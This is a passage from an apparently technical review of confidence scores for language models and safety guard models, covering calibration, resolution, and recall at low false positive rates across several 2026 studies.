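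The formula is an approximation because the units digit depends on the tens digit. A model that had started with 8 might have gone on to write 80 or 88. An exact average would need the units probabilities after every possible tens digit, but an API returns them only for the tens digit the model wrote. The method also assumes that each digit is a separate token, so it needs changes for models that write "95" as one token.

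A dataset of product searches had the most distinct scores, at 2,227. On SST-2, reaching the 98% accuracy target required rejecting 28.1% of the sentences with the digit average and 39.7% with the written number. The written number required more rejections because it had no threshold between the one that rejected 23.6%, which gave 97.9% accuracy on the rest, and the one that rejected 39.7%, which gave 98.7%.

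The result in this example depends heavily on the choice of target. The published figures imply that the looser threshold on the written number accepted 14 wrong answers among about 667. With 13, its accuracy would have been 98.05%, and the written number would have met the target with fewer rejections than the digit average. Coarse scores force large jumps between thresholds, but how many extra answers must be rejected to meet a target depends on whether the target falls just above or just below the accuracy at an available threshold.

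The averages over all four tasks are a better guide. The accuracy–rejection curve shows accuracy on the accepted cases as the system rejects more cases, and a larger area under the curve is better. Merdjanovska and colleagues computed this area twice, connecting the available thresholds with straight lines and then with steps. The AUC in the table is for telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones, and the cost is relative to asking only for the label.

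| Score (Qwen3-32B) | Area with lines | Area with steps | AUC | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among four runs | 0.808 | 0.683 | 0.573 | 4.0 |
| Stated confidence | 0.758 | 0.713 | 0.661 | 1.7 |
| Stated confidence, two guesses requested | 0.757 | 0.731 | 0.689 | 2.3 |
| Mean stated confidence over four runs | 0.741 | 0.734 | 0.678 | 6.8 |
| Probability of the label's tokens | 0.723 | 0.723 | 0.623 | 1.0 |
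| Digit average | not reported | 0.736 | 0.670 | 1.7 |

Drawing the curve with steps instead of straight lines reduces the area under it most for sampled agreement, because four runs often agree completely. By convention, the curve ends at 100% accuracy when the system rejects everything. If 80% of cases are unanimous and 75% of those are right, a straight line rises from 75% to 100% over a range that contains no thresholds. This adds 10 percentage points to the area, similar to the 12.5 points that agreement lost here. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, switching to steps moved agreement from first to last among the four scores.

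The digit average has the largest area with steps, but its AUC is only slightly higher than the written number's (0.670 against 0.661). Common AUC software gives ties half credit. If the software used here did the same, splitting ties at random would not have changed the AUC, so the small increase reflects real information in the digit probabilities. Much of the larger gain in area probably comes from having more thresholds. Asking for two guesses gave a better AUC than the digit average and required no token probabilities.

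A fine-grained score can still produce a poor ranking. The probability of the label's tokens had almost no ties, but its AUC was just 0.623. When the model reasoned first, that AUC fell to 0.529, close to chance, while the AUC of stated confidence stayed at 0.659.

### Content moderation and newer models

Token-based scores did better in a test closer to the work of a guard model. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six open-weight models on about 1,400 items, roughly half of them harmful, from seven safety datasets. Each model chose between two lettered options, "flag" and "do not flag", and stated its confidence from 1 to 10. For all six models, the probability of the chosen letter gave the lowest area under the risk–coverage curve, which means the lowest average error rate across all coverage levels. Stated confidence and agreement among five runs both did worse. Stated confidence was better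 calibrated than the token-based score for every model, so choosing between the two by calibration error would have favored the score with the worse curve.

Accepting only the most confident half of the verdicts helped some models more than others. It cut the error rate of Qwen2.5-32B from 13.6% to 4.4%, but OLMo 2 7B, which missed 54% of the harmful items, still had an error rate of 24.7%. Temperature scaling reduced calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. As expected with two options, it did not change the verdicts or their ranking by confidence.

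Newer models' stated confidence is not necessarily more useful. In *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals*, Cacioli (2026) gave 20 models 524 test items and asked each model whether it would keep or withdraw its answer and whether it would bet on it, which together gave four levels of confidence. The AUC for separating right answers from wrong ones was 0.717 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the highest of the 20, and 0.646 for GPT-5.4. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 96.6% of its answers, and its accuracy was almost the same on those it kept (94.3%) as on those it withdrew (94.4%).

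DeepSeek-R1 had an AUC of 0.031, far below chance. It was right on 98.6% of the answers it withdrew and on only 25.3% of those it kept. Reversing the score would give an AUC of 0.969, higher than that of any other model. A model without useful information about its errors would score near 0.5, so it is more likely that DeepSeek-R1 mixed up the two options. An operator can catch this kind of failure with a few dozen labelled cases.

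Cacioli also reports accuracy at fixed levels of coverage. For example, GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 92.4% on all items to 96.8% on the most confident 30%. But a score with four levels has at most four thresholds, so most of the coverage levels in the study must fall within a group of tied items. Accuracy at those levels depends partly on how the program happened to order the tied items.

### A judge that reasons before it gives a probability

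*Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) examines how many of a model's answers an operator could use without review. Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model, answered 10,705 questions, almost all of which asked for a fact from a given passage, and got 81% right. The same model then judged each answer in a separate call. It read the passage, the question and the answer, wrote a reason of up to 300 characters, and then stated the probability that the answer was correct.

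They compared the judge with several other scores, including a probability that the model wrote along with its answer and the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. They also tested Laya, an open-weight decision model, and a simple classifier that they trained on Gemma's internal activations. The last three columns of the table show the share of answers that could be automated at a given accuracy using each score, and the first row shows the limit for a perfect ranking.

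| Score | Distinct values | AUC | ≥ 90% accuracy | ≥ 95% | ≥ 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect ranking | – | 1.00 | 90% | 85% | 84% |
| Classifier on internal activations | many | 0.88 | 85.5% | 62.1% | 38.2% |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | many | 0.80 | 71.8% | 15.4% | 8.4% |
| Laya | many | 0.74 | 57.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Judge, reason first | 13 | 0.72 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Confidence written with the answer | 8 | 0.57 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

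The judge and Laya have similar AUCs and the same resolution, 0.029, but at 90% accuracy Laya could automate more than half of the answers and the judge almost none. The judge was limited by ties, because it gave nearly all answers the same score. Its highest scores covered 0.5% of the answers, and lowering the threshold any further brought accuracy below 90%. At 95% accuracy, Laya also failed, despite its continuous scores, because too many wrong answers were among its highest-scoring ones. A finer score would therefore have helped the judge at the 90% target, but at 95% it would also have needed to rank the answers better.

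Calibration error did not reveal either problem. The judge, the confidence written with the answer, and Laya all had an expected calibration error of 0.07, the lowest in the study. The classifier on internal activations had an error of 0.22 but automated by far the most answers. It kept part of this advantage on six datasets that were not in its training data, where it could automate 20.7% of answers at 95% accuracy and no other score could automate more than 0.4%.

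The study doesn't show that reasoning caused the judge's ties, because Alves and Vermeersch did not run the judge without the written reason. They also didn't read the judge's token probabilities, which might have separated many of the tied answers. A model with 2 billion parameters is a weak judge by current standards. Larger models also output few distinct scores, but their errors might fall lower on the scale.

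### How strict the error targets were

A target of 95% accuracy sounds demanding, but it permits far more errors than a 1% false positive rate does. Count every wrong answer that the system accepts as a false positive. If the model is right on a share *a* of all cases, and the system accepts a share *c* of them with accuracy *A*, then

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{c\,(1-A)}{1-a}$$

The classifier on internal activations automated 62.1% of answers at 95% accuracy, so its FPR was 0.621 × 0.05 / 0.19, or about 16%. At 97% accuracy, its FPR was still 6%. For GPT-4o mini with temperature scaling, the 5% error limit that Sun and colleagues used corresponds to an FPR of roughly 20–40%. A model that is right 90% of the time and automates 70% of cases would need to be about 99.9% accurate on those cases to reach an FPR of 1%, and a test set of 300 cases is too small to establish that accuracy.

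The results of Alves and Vermeersch give rough upper limits on recall, the share of right answers that the system accepts, at 1% FPR. About 2,000 answers were wrong, so a 1% FPR allows about 20 of them to be accepted. When a threshold on the judge's score accepted more than the top 0.5% of answers, fewer than 90% of the accepted answers were right. With at most 20 wrong answers, such a threshold could accept fewer than 180 of the roughly 8,700 right ones, so the judge's recall was at most about 2%. The same reasoning gives at most about 4% for Laya and 10% for the probability of the answer's tokens.

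These limits cover both kinds of error in a model's answers. A guard model's false alarms are harder to infer, because selective risk counts a missed harmful message and a blocked harmless one equally. In Sun and colleagues' datasets, 62–66% of cases were positive, and Hu's datasets were balanced. When harm is rare, selective risk, like accuracy, can favor a guard model that flags nothing. In the imagined service with 1,000 harmful requests in a million, the risk at full coverage is 0.1% for such a model and 1.1% for the one that catches 400 harmful requests.

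A direct test would set the threshold on the harm score alone and count false alarms only among harmless messages. Hu has published the verdicts and confidence scores for every item, so anyone could run this test without calling the models again. About 700 of the items are harmless, so a 1% limit would allow about seven false alarms.

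## Measured calibration and resolution

Most papers on language models' confidence report calibration error but not resolution, so readers can't tell whether a well-calibrated score is also informative. In October 2026, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg published *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, which reports both for stated confidence, sampled agreement and a probe (a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations). They registered their hypotheses and pass rules before running the experiments.

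### Three scores for the same answers

Ghosh and colleagues tested five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on six sets of 500 questions, three about facts and three about mathematics. For stated confidence, the model chose one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea", and the researchers gave each label a fixed probability. For sampled agreement, the model answered each question ten times. The probe read the activations at the end of the question, before the model wrote anything. They then recalibrated the scores separately for each combination of model and question set.

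All three scores exist for 842 test questions, of which the models answered 28% correctly.

| Score | ECE | Reliability (lower is better) | Resolution (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.0017 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.034 | 0.0022 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among ten runs | 0.068 | 0.0081 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence has the best ECE of the three but the worst Brier score. Compared with stated confidence, agreement is 0.006 worse on reliability and 0.032 better on resolution. The square root of the resolution is the typical distance between the accuracy at one score value and the overall accuracy. That distance is 18 percentage points for stated confidence and 25 for agreement.

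Stated confidence, like a constant base-rate score, has a low ECE because its recalibrated values stay close to the base rate, where they can be accurate without giving an operator much information. In nine of the ten pairings that supplied the 842 questions, recalibrated stated confidence never exceeded 0.50. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that agreement plausibly has a higher ECE because ten runs often agree completely, which puts many scores far from the base rate, where a mistake produces a larger calibration gap.

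The difference in reliability between stated confidence and the probe is probably noise. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) points out that measured reliability is biased upward, because random variation can only add to a squared gap. With 842 questions in up to ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated score would have a reliability term of about 0.001 to 0.002. Only the reliability term for agreement is clearly above that range.

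The cap of 0.50 has a direct consequence for strict thresholds. Treat right answers as the positives and accepted wrong answers as false positives. If no group of answers is right more than a share *q* of the time, the precision of any threshold is at most *q*, and rearranging the formula for precision gives

$$\text{recall} \;\le\; \text{FPR} \times \frac{1-\pi}{\pi} \times \frac{q}{1-q}$$

With π = 0.28 and *q* = 0.50, recall at 1% FPR is at most 2.6%. In a question set where only one answer in ten is right, the limit is 9%. To reach 40% recall at the overall base rate, an operator would need a group of answers that are right 94% of the time. So in nine of the ten pairings, stated confidence was well calibrated and almost useless at 1% FPR. (This assumes that the recalibrated values match the true accuracies, which 100 test questions per pairing can only roughly confirm.)

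Even the resolution of 0.032 may overstate how informative stated confidence is. The 842 questions come from pairings with very different accuracies, and recalibrating each pairing separately builds that difference into the scores. Two equally large question sets with accuracies of 10% and 46% would give a resolution of 0.032 if every question were scored at its set's average accuracy. Consistent with this, the rank correlation between stated confidence and the probe rose from 0.09 to 0.83 after recalibration, and Ghosh and colleagues attribute most of the rise to differences in difficulty. These differences raise the resolution of all three scores. If they add the same amount to each, the advantage of agreement within a single question set is more than two to one.

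The probe's place in the middle is unsurprising, since the researchers trained it to predict whether the ten answers would disagree, not whether the answer was right. In effect, it estimates agreement using little compute, because the model has to process the question only once.

The audit is limited as evidence about judges because its models are small by current standards and assess their own answers, while a guard model assesses someone else's text. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* found a similar pattern in two reasoning models, again for their own answers. A probe had almost no reliability error and the higher resolution, while stated confidence was overconfident and had low resolution. The errors of both stated confidence and token probabilities were concentrated at high confidence, where a strict threshold for accepting answers would be.

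### Three ways of asking

Stated confidence also depends on how the prompt asks for it. Ghosh and colleagues asked for confidence on the same questions in three ways: as a whole number from 0 to 100, as one of the five labels, and as a choice between answering and passing. In the third, the model would earn 1 point for a right answer, lose 2 for a wrong one and get 0 for a pass. If *p* is the model's confidence that its answer is right, its expected score for answering is *p* − 2(1 − *p*), which is higher than the 0 for passing when *p* is above 2/3.

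| Formats compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Number and label | 0.13 |
| Number and answer-or-pass | −0.07 |
| Label and answer-or-pass | 0.25 |

The researchers had set a correlation of 0.60 as the minimum for treating the formats as measurements of one quantity. The numerical format did especially badly. The model stated a confidence of 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 cases, and it declined to answer 26.8% of those questions, although anyone who was 90% sure would answer. Because the stated numbers hardly vary, they can't track anything closely, which explains part of the weak correlation. The lack of variation also makes them poor thresholds for an operator.

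Larger models were much more consistent on an easier test. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had four models rate their confidence from 1 to 10 and then on a scale of ten phrases, from "not at all" to "completely". The intraclass correlation between the two sets of ratings, which is 1 when they are identical, was 0.95 for GPT-5.2 mini, 0.94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.88 for a Qwen3 reasoning model and 0.78 for Llama 3.3 70B.

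The two results are compatible. Ten ordered phrases are close to a translation of the numbers 1 to 10, but deciding whether to risk a penalty is a different task. The models also differ greatly in size. But even an intraclass correlation of 0.95 doesn't show that a threshold would keep the same FPR after the prompt is reworded. If a new prompt moves 2% of harmless messages from a score of 90 to 95, the correlation will hardly change, but the FPR at a threshold of 95 will rise from 1% to 3%. An operator who edits the prompt should set the threshold again.

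### Ratings of effort, and forecasts

Bhattacharyya and colleagues' main question was whether some other self-rating predicts mistakes better than confidence does. Twelve models worked on 38 tasks, including programming, mathematics, translation and moral judgment. After each answer, the model rated its confidence, effort, understanding and ability from 1 to 10, along with how pleasant the task was, how it affected the model's self-esteem and whether it helped the model's goals. The researchers stretched each rating to run from 0 to 1 and reversed effort, so that low effort predicts success. They then applied Murphy's decomposition. Averaging their published values over the twelve models gives these results for the harder tasks:

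| Self-rating | Reliability (lower is better) | Resolution (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Effort (reversed) | 0.042 | 0.046 |
| Ability | 0.175 | 0.027 |
| Confidence | 0.202 | 0.020 |
| Pleasantness | 0.107 | 0.013 |

Effort ratings had higher resolution than confidence ratings for all twelve models on the harder tasks, and for ten of the twelve on the standard ones. Effort ratings spread over the whole scale, while confidence ratings were almost always too high. The study doesn't establish why, but training on human preferences may reward models for sounding sure of an answer and not for claiming that it was easy.

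Pleasantness ratings follow the pattern from the Qwen2.5 audit. They have about half the reliability error of confidence ratings and even less resolution, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues attribute the low error to ratings near the middle of the scale. The reliability column needs some caution because a rating of 8 out of 10 is not a stated 80% probability of being right, so the errors depend partly on how the researchers converted ratings into probabilities. The conversion does not affect resolution as long as the same cases share a bin.

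Measured resolution depends on how the ratings are binned. On the standard tasks, confidence had a resolution of 0.001 or less for five of the twelve models, and 0.000 for Gemini 3 Flash. The bins were set by quantiles of the ratings so that each would hold about the same number of cases. If a model rates its confidence at 10 more than 90% of the time, this method can leave only one bin, and resolution is then zero regardless of the other ratings. An operator who wants to flag wrong answers at a 1% FPR would flag only the answers with the lowest confidence, so the few lower ratings could still be useful if a small group of those answers was nearly always wrong.

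Forecasts of real events come closer to what a judge does, since the model gives a probability for a yes-or-no question instead of grading its own answer. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, took 3,000 settled questions from the prediction market Polymarket and gave six models nothing but the question. For Claude Opus, the decomposition was as follows:

| Questions settled | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
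|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2024 | 0.023 | 0.048 | 0.233 | 0.207 |
| From 30 June 2025 | 0.012 | 0.034 | 0.215 | 0.193 |

Nearly all the later questions were settled after Opus's training data ended. Opus was better calibrated but less informative on these questions than on the earlier ones, although the confidence intervals for the two periods overlap. Li and colleagues think that models give forecasts closer to the base rate when the outcome can't have been in their training data. In support of this, the squared errors of the four Claude models they tested had an average correlation of 0.75 on the later questions, up from 0.53 on the earlier ones. The lower Brier score on the later questions doesn't indicate better forecasting, because the uncertainty term fell by more than the score did.

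These studies used different models, tasks and bins, but stated probabilities had low resolution in all of them. Dividing resolution by uncertainty gives the share of the possible improvement over a constant score that a recalibrated score would achieve. This share is 16% for stated confidence in the Qwen2.5 audit, 16% for Opus on the later questions, and about a tenth for confidence on Bhattacharyya and colleagues' harder tasks. It is 31% for agreement among ten runs. Calibration was also a poor guide to resolution. Compared with other scores in the same study, effort was best on both measures, agreement was worst on calibration but best on resolution, and pleasantness was fairly good on calibration but bad on resolution.

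### The first calibration study of guard models

None of those scores came from a guard model. Liu and colleagues made the first broad measurements of guard models' calibration in 2024, testing nine models on twelve sets of prompts and responses. Besides the saturated scores, they found high calibration errors throughout. WildGuard had the lowest average ECE for classifying prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest for classifying responses, at 11.4%. The highest averages were about 28% for both tasks.

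These averages combine different kinds of error. Two of the seven prompt sets contain only harmful prompts, so they can't be used to measure false alarms, and a high ECE on them mostly reflects harmful prompts the model missed. The first Llama Guard had an ECE of 68.1% on one of these sets.

Liu and colleagues also tried to repair the calibration without retraining, using temperature scaling, contextual calibration and batch calibration. Contextual calibration gives the guard model a blank message and divides each verdict's probability by the probability that verdict received for the blank. Batch calibration does much the same with average probabilities over a batch of messages. For a choice between "safe" and "unsafe", the last two methods only add a constant to the logit gap.

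Like temperature scaling, both methods therefore keep the messages of a test set in the same order, so recall at 1% FPR stays the same, but the expected calibration error (ECE) changes. WildGuard assigned a blank message a 99.5% probability of being safe, so contextual calibration multiplied the model's odds of "unsafe" by about 200. Its ECE fell from 4.4% to 0.2% on a set of purely harmful prompts but rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's moderation data. On average, its ECE rose from 14.4% to 24.1%.

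### LLaDA-Guard and its competitors

A newer comparison, from September 2026, covers thirteen guard models and includes a new way of scoring. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, built LLaDA-Guard on a masked diffusion model, a language model that learns to fill in hidden words anywhere in a text. To score a message, it hides some of the words and measures how well it can restore them when told that the message is safe, and again when told that it is unsafe. The score is

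$$s = \log p(\text{text} \mid \text{unsafe}) - \log p(\text{text} \mid \text{safe})$$

If the two probabilities were the true ones, a threshold on *s* would give the highest possible recall at any given false positive rate, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma. LLaDA-Guard only estimates these probabilities, from three random choices of hidden words per label, so the lemma doesn't guarantee anything about its recall.

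The table shows six of the thirteen models. AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, measures ranking. F1 combines precision and recall at the default threshold of 0.50. Log loss is the average logarithmic score.

| Guard model | AUPRC | F1 | ECE | Log loss | Flagged among harmless PHTest prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 94.1% | 82.8% | 13.8% | 0.48 | 19.8% |
| WildGuard 7B | 92.7% | 84.8% | 10.9% | 0.48 | 23.0% |
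| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 92.7% | 84.9% | 8.8% | 0.33 | 12.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 87.3% | 78.1% | 9.5% | 0.47 | 5.2% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 84.1% | 75.8% | 12.7% | 1.69 | 6.8% |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 71.8% | 35.7% | 16.1% | 0.51 | 2.0% |

Qwen3Guard was best at ranking messages but only eighth in calibration, while Llama Guard 3 was second in calibration and ninth in ranking. On ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot prompts, Qwen3Guard had a higher AUPRC than LLaDA-Guard (89.8% against 84.5%) but a much lower F1 (68.9% against 77.6%). This suggests that 0.50 is the wrong threshold for Qwen3Guard on this dataset. An operator can fix that by tuning the threshold, but tuning can't fix a poor ranking. AUPRC is an average over all thresholds, so Qwen3Guard's higher score doesn't show that it catches more at 1% FPR.

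Calibration error is also less reproducible than these decimals suggest. Both studies tested Llama Guard 3 on OpenAI's moderation data, ToxicChat and XSTest. Liu and colleagues measured ECEs of 13.9%, 14.5% and 13.9% respectively, while Lek and colleagues measured 7.1%, 7.7% and 7.7%, about half as high. Differences in prompts, bins or data processing could be responsible. A gap of two or three points between guard models in different papers is therefore very weak evidence that one is better calibrated.

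### Confident errors among harmless messages

Lek and colleagues also measured something closer to an operator's concern, the share of all test items that a guard model gets wrong with more than 90% confidence. Their plot of this rate against ECE puts LLaDA-Guard near the low corner and Qwen3Guard substantially higher on both. But the rate counts confident misses along with confident false alarms. With π for the share of harmful items and *s* for the probability of "unsafe",

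$$\text{confident error rate} = \pi \Pr(s < 0.1 \mid \text{harmful}) + (1-\pi)\Pr(s > 0.9 \mid \text{harmless})$$

Only the last probability is a false positive rate (FPR), at a threshold of 0.90. If half the items are harmful and the confident error rate is 3%, that FPR could be anything from 0 to 6%. A saturated guard model may also need a threshold far above 0.90. The confident error rate counts a harmless message at 0.91 the same as one at 0.9999, although a stricter threshold would let the first through and the second might still outscore most harmful messages.

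Llama Guard 4's log loss shows that it made some errors with extreme confidence. Its ECE is ordinary, but its log loss is 1.69, while a constant score of 0.50 would get 0.69. Its Brier score of 0.127 suggests that it got roughly 13% of items wrong. If those errors account for nearly all of the loss, each one contributed about 13 on average, which corresponds to a probability of around two in a million for the correct label. It is unclear how many of these extreme errors were false alarms.

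The last column of the table isolates false alarms, but only at the default threshold. PHTest consists of harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a question about killing a mosquito. None of the thirteen models had an FPR as low as 1% on them. ShieldGemma 27B came closest, but its ECE on these prompts was 12.1%. Overconfidence can explain at most 2 of those 12 percentage points, because the model was wrong on only 2% of the prompts. The rest must be underconfidence, meaning that ShieldGemma correctly passed harmless prompts but with less confidence than its accuracy warranted. Underconfidence of this kind raises ECE but causes no false alarms at the default threshold.

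Another set, NotInject, has 339 harmless prompts containing words typical of attempts to hijack a chatbot's instructions. LLaDA-Guard flagged none of them, so its FPR on such prompts is below about 0.9% with 95% confidence. At the same threshold, it flagged 12.1% of PHTest. A false positive rate therefore depends on the mix of harmless messages as well as on the guard model, and an operator needs to measure it on traffic like their own. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard each flagged five NotInject prompts. Qwen3Guard's false alarms had an average confidence of about 78%, so a higher threshold would probably remove most of them, but one of WildGuard's had a confidence of 99.4%.

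Some confident false alarms have identifiable causes. Liu and colleagues found that the first Llama Guard's probability of "unsafe" was 24.5% for a blank message and 81.8% for a message containing only the word "unsafe". Lek and colleagues paired the same 250 safe replies with safe prompts and then with unsafe ones. The unsafe prompts raised the share of replies flagged by 42.4 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 30.8 for WildGuard and 6.0 for LLaDA-Guard. NemoGuard and ShieldGemma, which use separate prompts for judging requests and replies, showed almost no such effect. A guard model that reacts to the request may block a chatbot's polite refusal of a harmful request, even though the refusal is harmless. Recalibration can't fix this, because the score doesn't show whether the prompt or the reply raised it.

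Neither study reports recall at a fixed false positive rate, although it could have been calculated in both. Liu and colleagues used five prompt sets that include harmless messages, 4,996 in total. ToxicChat alone has 2,491 of these, which allows 24 false alarms at a 1% limit but only two at 0.1%. The Aegis test set has 126, which allows one at 1% and none at 0.1%.

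## Tests at low false positive rates

Chegini and colleagues measured recall at low false positive rates for eleven open-weight models, each with and without written reasoning. Reasoning usually made a model more accurate at the default threshold, but it lowered every model's average recall at a 1% false positive rate.

### How the test worked

The models did two tasks. In the safety task, they classified prompts or replies from nine labelled test sets. In the hallucination task, which used six test sets from the HaluBench collection, they read a question, a source text and an answer, and decided whether the source supported the answer. A false positive in this second task is a supported answer that a model flags as unsupported.

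Five of the models were ordinary chat models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Three were reasoning models: QwQ-32B, K2-Think and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. The other three each had extra training for one of the tasks. Chegini and colleagues trained a Llama 3 8B model on the GuardReasoner dataset, which pairs safety labels with written explanations, and used two existing hallucination detectors, Lynx 8B and Lynx 70B.

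In the reasoning condition, the researchers let a model finish its explanation, then appended the opening of the "classification" field and read the logits of the two possible verdicts. In the direct condition, they appended the same opening right after the prompt. Reasoning models think by default, so the researchers gave them an empty thinking block to skip this step.

### Recall with and without reasoning

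The table shows recall at 1% FPR, averaged over the test sets with larger sets counting for more.

| Model | Safety, direct | Safety, reasoning | Hallucination, direct | Hallucination, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B | 21.7% | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 31.8% | 29.5% | 29.0% | 20.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 33.5% | 21.7% | 46.1% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 32.6% | 30.4% | 46.1% | 38.0% |
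| Qwen2.5 32B | 36.1% | 24.1% | 51.0% | 32.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 31.7% | 8.1% | 51.8% | 39.2% |
| K2-Think | 39.8% | 16.1% | 54.4% | 53.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 39.9% | 22.3% | 51.3% | 35.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained for safety | 40.0% | 13.8% | – | – |
| Lynx 8B | – | – | 46.5% | 35.4% |
| Lynx 70B | – | – | 56.0% | 52.7% |

Direct answers had higher recall than reasoning in all 19 comparisons, although reasoning had higher accuracy in 16. For the Llama model trained for safety, reasoning raised accuracy from 76.9% to 80.6% but cut recall at 1% FPR from 40.0% to 13.8%. Its recall fell on all nine test sets.

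At 0.1% FPR, that model's recall was 19.8% without reasoning and 3.7% with it. In the imagined service, where 1,000 of a million requests are harmful, the model without reasoning would catch 198 harmful requests and raise 999 false alarms, so about one alarm in six would be correct.

At looser limits, the results for the two tasks differ. In hallucination detection, none of the ten models had higher average recall with reasoning at 1% FPR, but five did at 5% and eight at 15%. On FinanceBench, a set of financial questions, QwQ-32B caught 92.0% of the unsupported answers at 15% FPR with reasoning and only 29.6% without it. Reasoning clearly helped the model check these answers, but it didn't help much at 1% FPR because too many of the model's remaining mistakes had very high scores.

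For safety, direct answers did better than answers with reasoning for all nine models at 5% FPR, and the AUC was higher without reasoning for seven of the nine. The accuracy gain from reasoning therefore came largely from a better-placed default threshold. On OpenAI's moderation data, the Llama model trained for safety was 81.4% accurate with reasoning and 66.6% without it, but a threshold set for 5% FPR would have made the direct version about 89% accurate. An operator who will tune the threshold anyway has little need for reasoning on this task, at least with these models.

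Training made the conflict worse for safety. Compared with the untrained Llama 3 8B, the trained model's recall at 1% FPR was 8.2 percentage points higher when it answered directly and 15.7 points lower when it reasoned. The explanations in its training data may have taught it to argue firmly for one verdict. But Lynx 8B, also built on Llama 3 8B, had higher recall than the untrained model whether or not it reasoned.

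### Drift toward certainty

Chegini and colleagues attribute the loss of recall to overconfidence that builds up during reasoning. Their main evidence is the token-by-token traces of the verdict probability, like the one that rose from 9% to 99% for a harmless message. They also averaged the traces of all false positives in each of four settings, three for safety and one for hallucinations. In all four, the average probability of the wrong verdict rose steadily to near certainty.

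The averages don't show that reasoning pushes harmless messages in general toward "unsafe", because the researchers selected the traces by how they ended. A false positive is by definition a harmless message whose final probability of "unsafe" is above 50%, so the average would end above 50% even if reasoning moved the probabilities for harmless messages up and down at random. The traces do show that the wrong verdicts had probabilities close to 100% by the end.

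Reasoning removed more than half of Llama 3 8B's false alarms in the safety task at the default threshold. Without reasoning, the model wrongly flagged 1,095 harmless cases. With reasoning, it cleared 705 of these and wrongly flagged 63 new ones, which left 453 false alarms. Of those, 86% were errors the model also made without reasoning. Recall at a 1% false positive rate still fell slightly, from 31.8% to 29.5%.

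Extreme scores alone can't explain such a fall, because stretching every logit gap equally would keep the cases in the same order. Reasoning must also have moved some harmless cases above harmful ones. This is consistent with plots of QwQ-32B's logit gaps, where more of the harmless cases had very high scores with reasoning.

Chance may account for some of the reordering, since each score depends on one piece of reasoning. If each of 1,000 harmless messages has a 3% chance that the reasoning goes wrong and ends in a near-certain "unsafe", about 30 will get top scores in any one run, three times as many as a 1% limit allows. The next run will produce a mostly different 30. Averaging the token-based scores of several runs would remove most of these false alarms. Chegini and colleagues did not test such averaging or measure sampled agreement.

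### The CovidQA exception

On CovidQA, a set of questions about COVID-19, reasoning raised QwQ-32B's recall at a 1% false positive rate from 26.6% to 70.6%. It also raised recall for K2-Think (from 44.0% to 79.6%), the distilled DeepSeek-R1 (from 36.2% to 79.4%) and the two larger Qwen2.5 models. It lowered recall for the other five models, including both versions of Lynx.

Chegini and colleagues attribute the QwQ-32B result to the model's low false positive rate at the default threshold, 2.4% with reasoning. The published rates imply 500 faithful and 500 unsupported answers, so the model wrongly flagged 12 faithful ones. A 1% limit allows five, so the stricter threshold had to exclude only seven. On PubMedQA, which also has 500 faithful answers, the model wrongly flagged 138, so the stricter threshold had to exclude 133. Recall on PubMedQA fell from 95.0% at the default threshold to 23.6%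 at the 1% limit.

This suggests comparing a reasoning judge's false positive rate at the default threshold with the allowed limit before using the judge at a strict threshold. If the rate is close to the limit, reasoning may well help. If it is ten or twenty times the limit, a strict threshold works only if nearly all of the false positives score below a useful share of the true positives, and after reasoning they often don't.

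### Token-based and stated scores from one prompt

Chegini and colleagues compared token-based scores with stated confidence using QwQ-32B on the safety task. Both scores came from a single prompt that asked for a verdict and a confidence from 0 to 100. The table shows recall at 1% FPR.

| Test set | Direct, token-based | Direct, stated | Reasoning, token-based | Reasoning, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
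| Aegis | 39.7% | 4.7% | 31.5% | 0.0% |
| BeaverTails | 20.0% | 0.0% | 7.7% | 0.0% |
| HarmBench | 10.6% | 0.0% | 6.2% | 0.0% |
| OpenAI moderation | 23.2% | 5.2% | 6.7% | 29.0% |
| SafeRLHF | 7.4% | 0.0% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| ToxicChat | 46.8% | 25.8% | 25.8% | 28.3% |
| WildGuardTest, prompts | 54.1% | 35.4% | 33.4% | 36.6% |
| WildGuardTest, replies | 21.1% | 0.0% | 13.8% | 7.2% |
| XSTest | 94.9% | 0.0% | 73.1% | 42.3% |
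| Weighted average | 30.6% | 10.0% | 16.8% | 15.5% |

When the model answered directly, the token-based score had about three times the average recall of stated confidence. Reasoning nearly eliminated the difference by lowering the recall of the token-based score and raising that of stated confidence. After reasoning, stated confidence was better on three of the nine sets: OpenAI's moderation data, ToxicChat and the WildGuardTest prompts.

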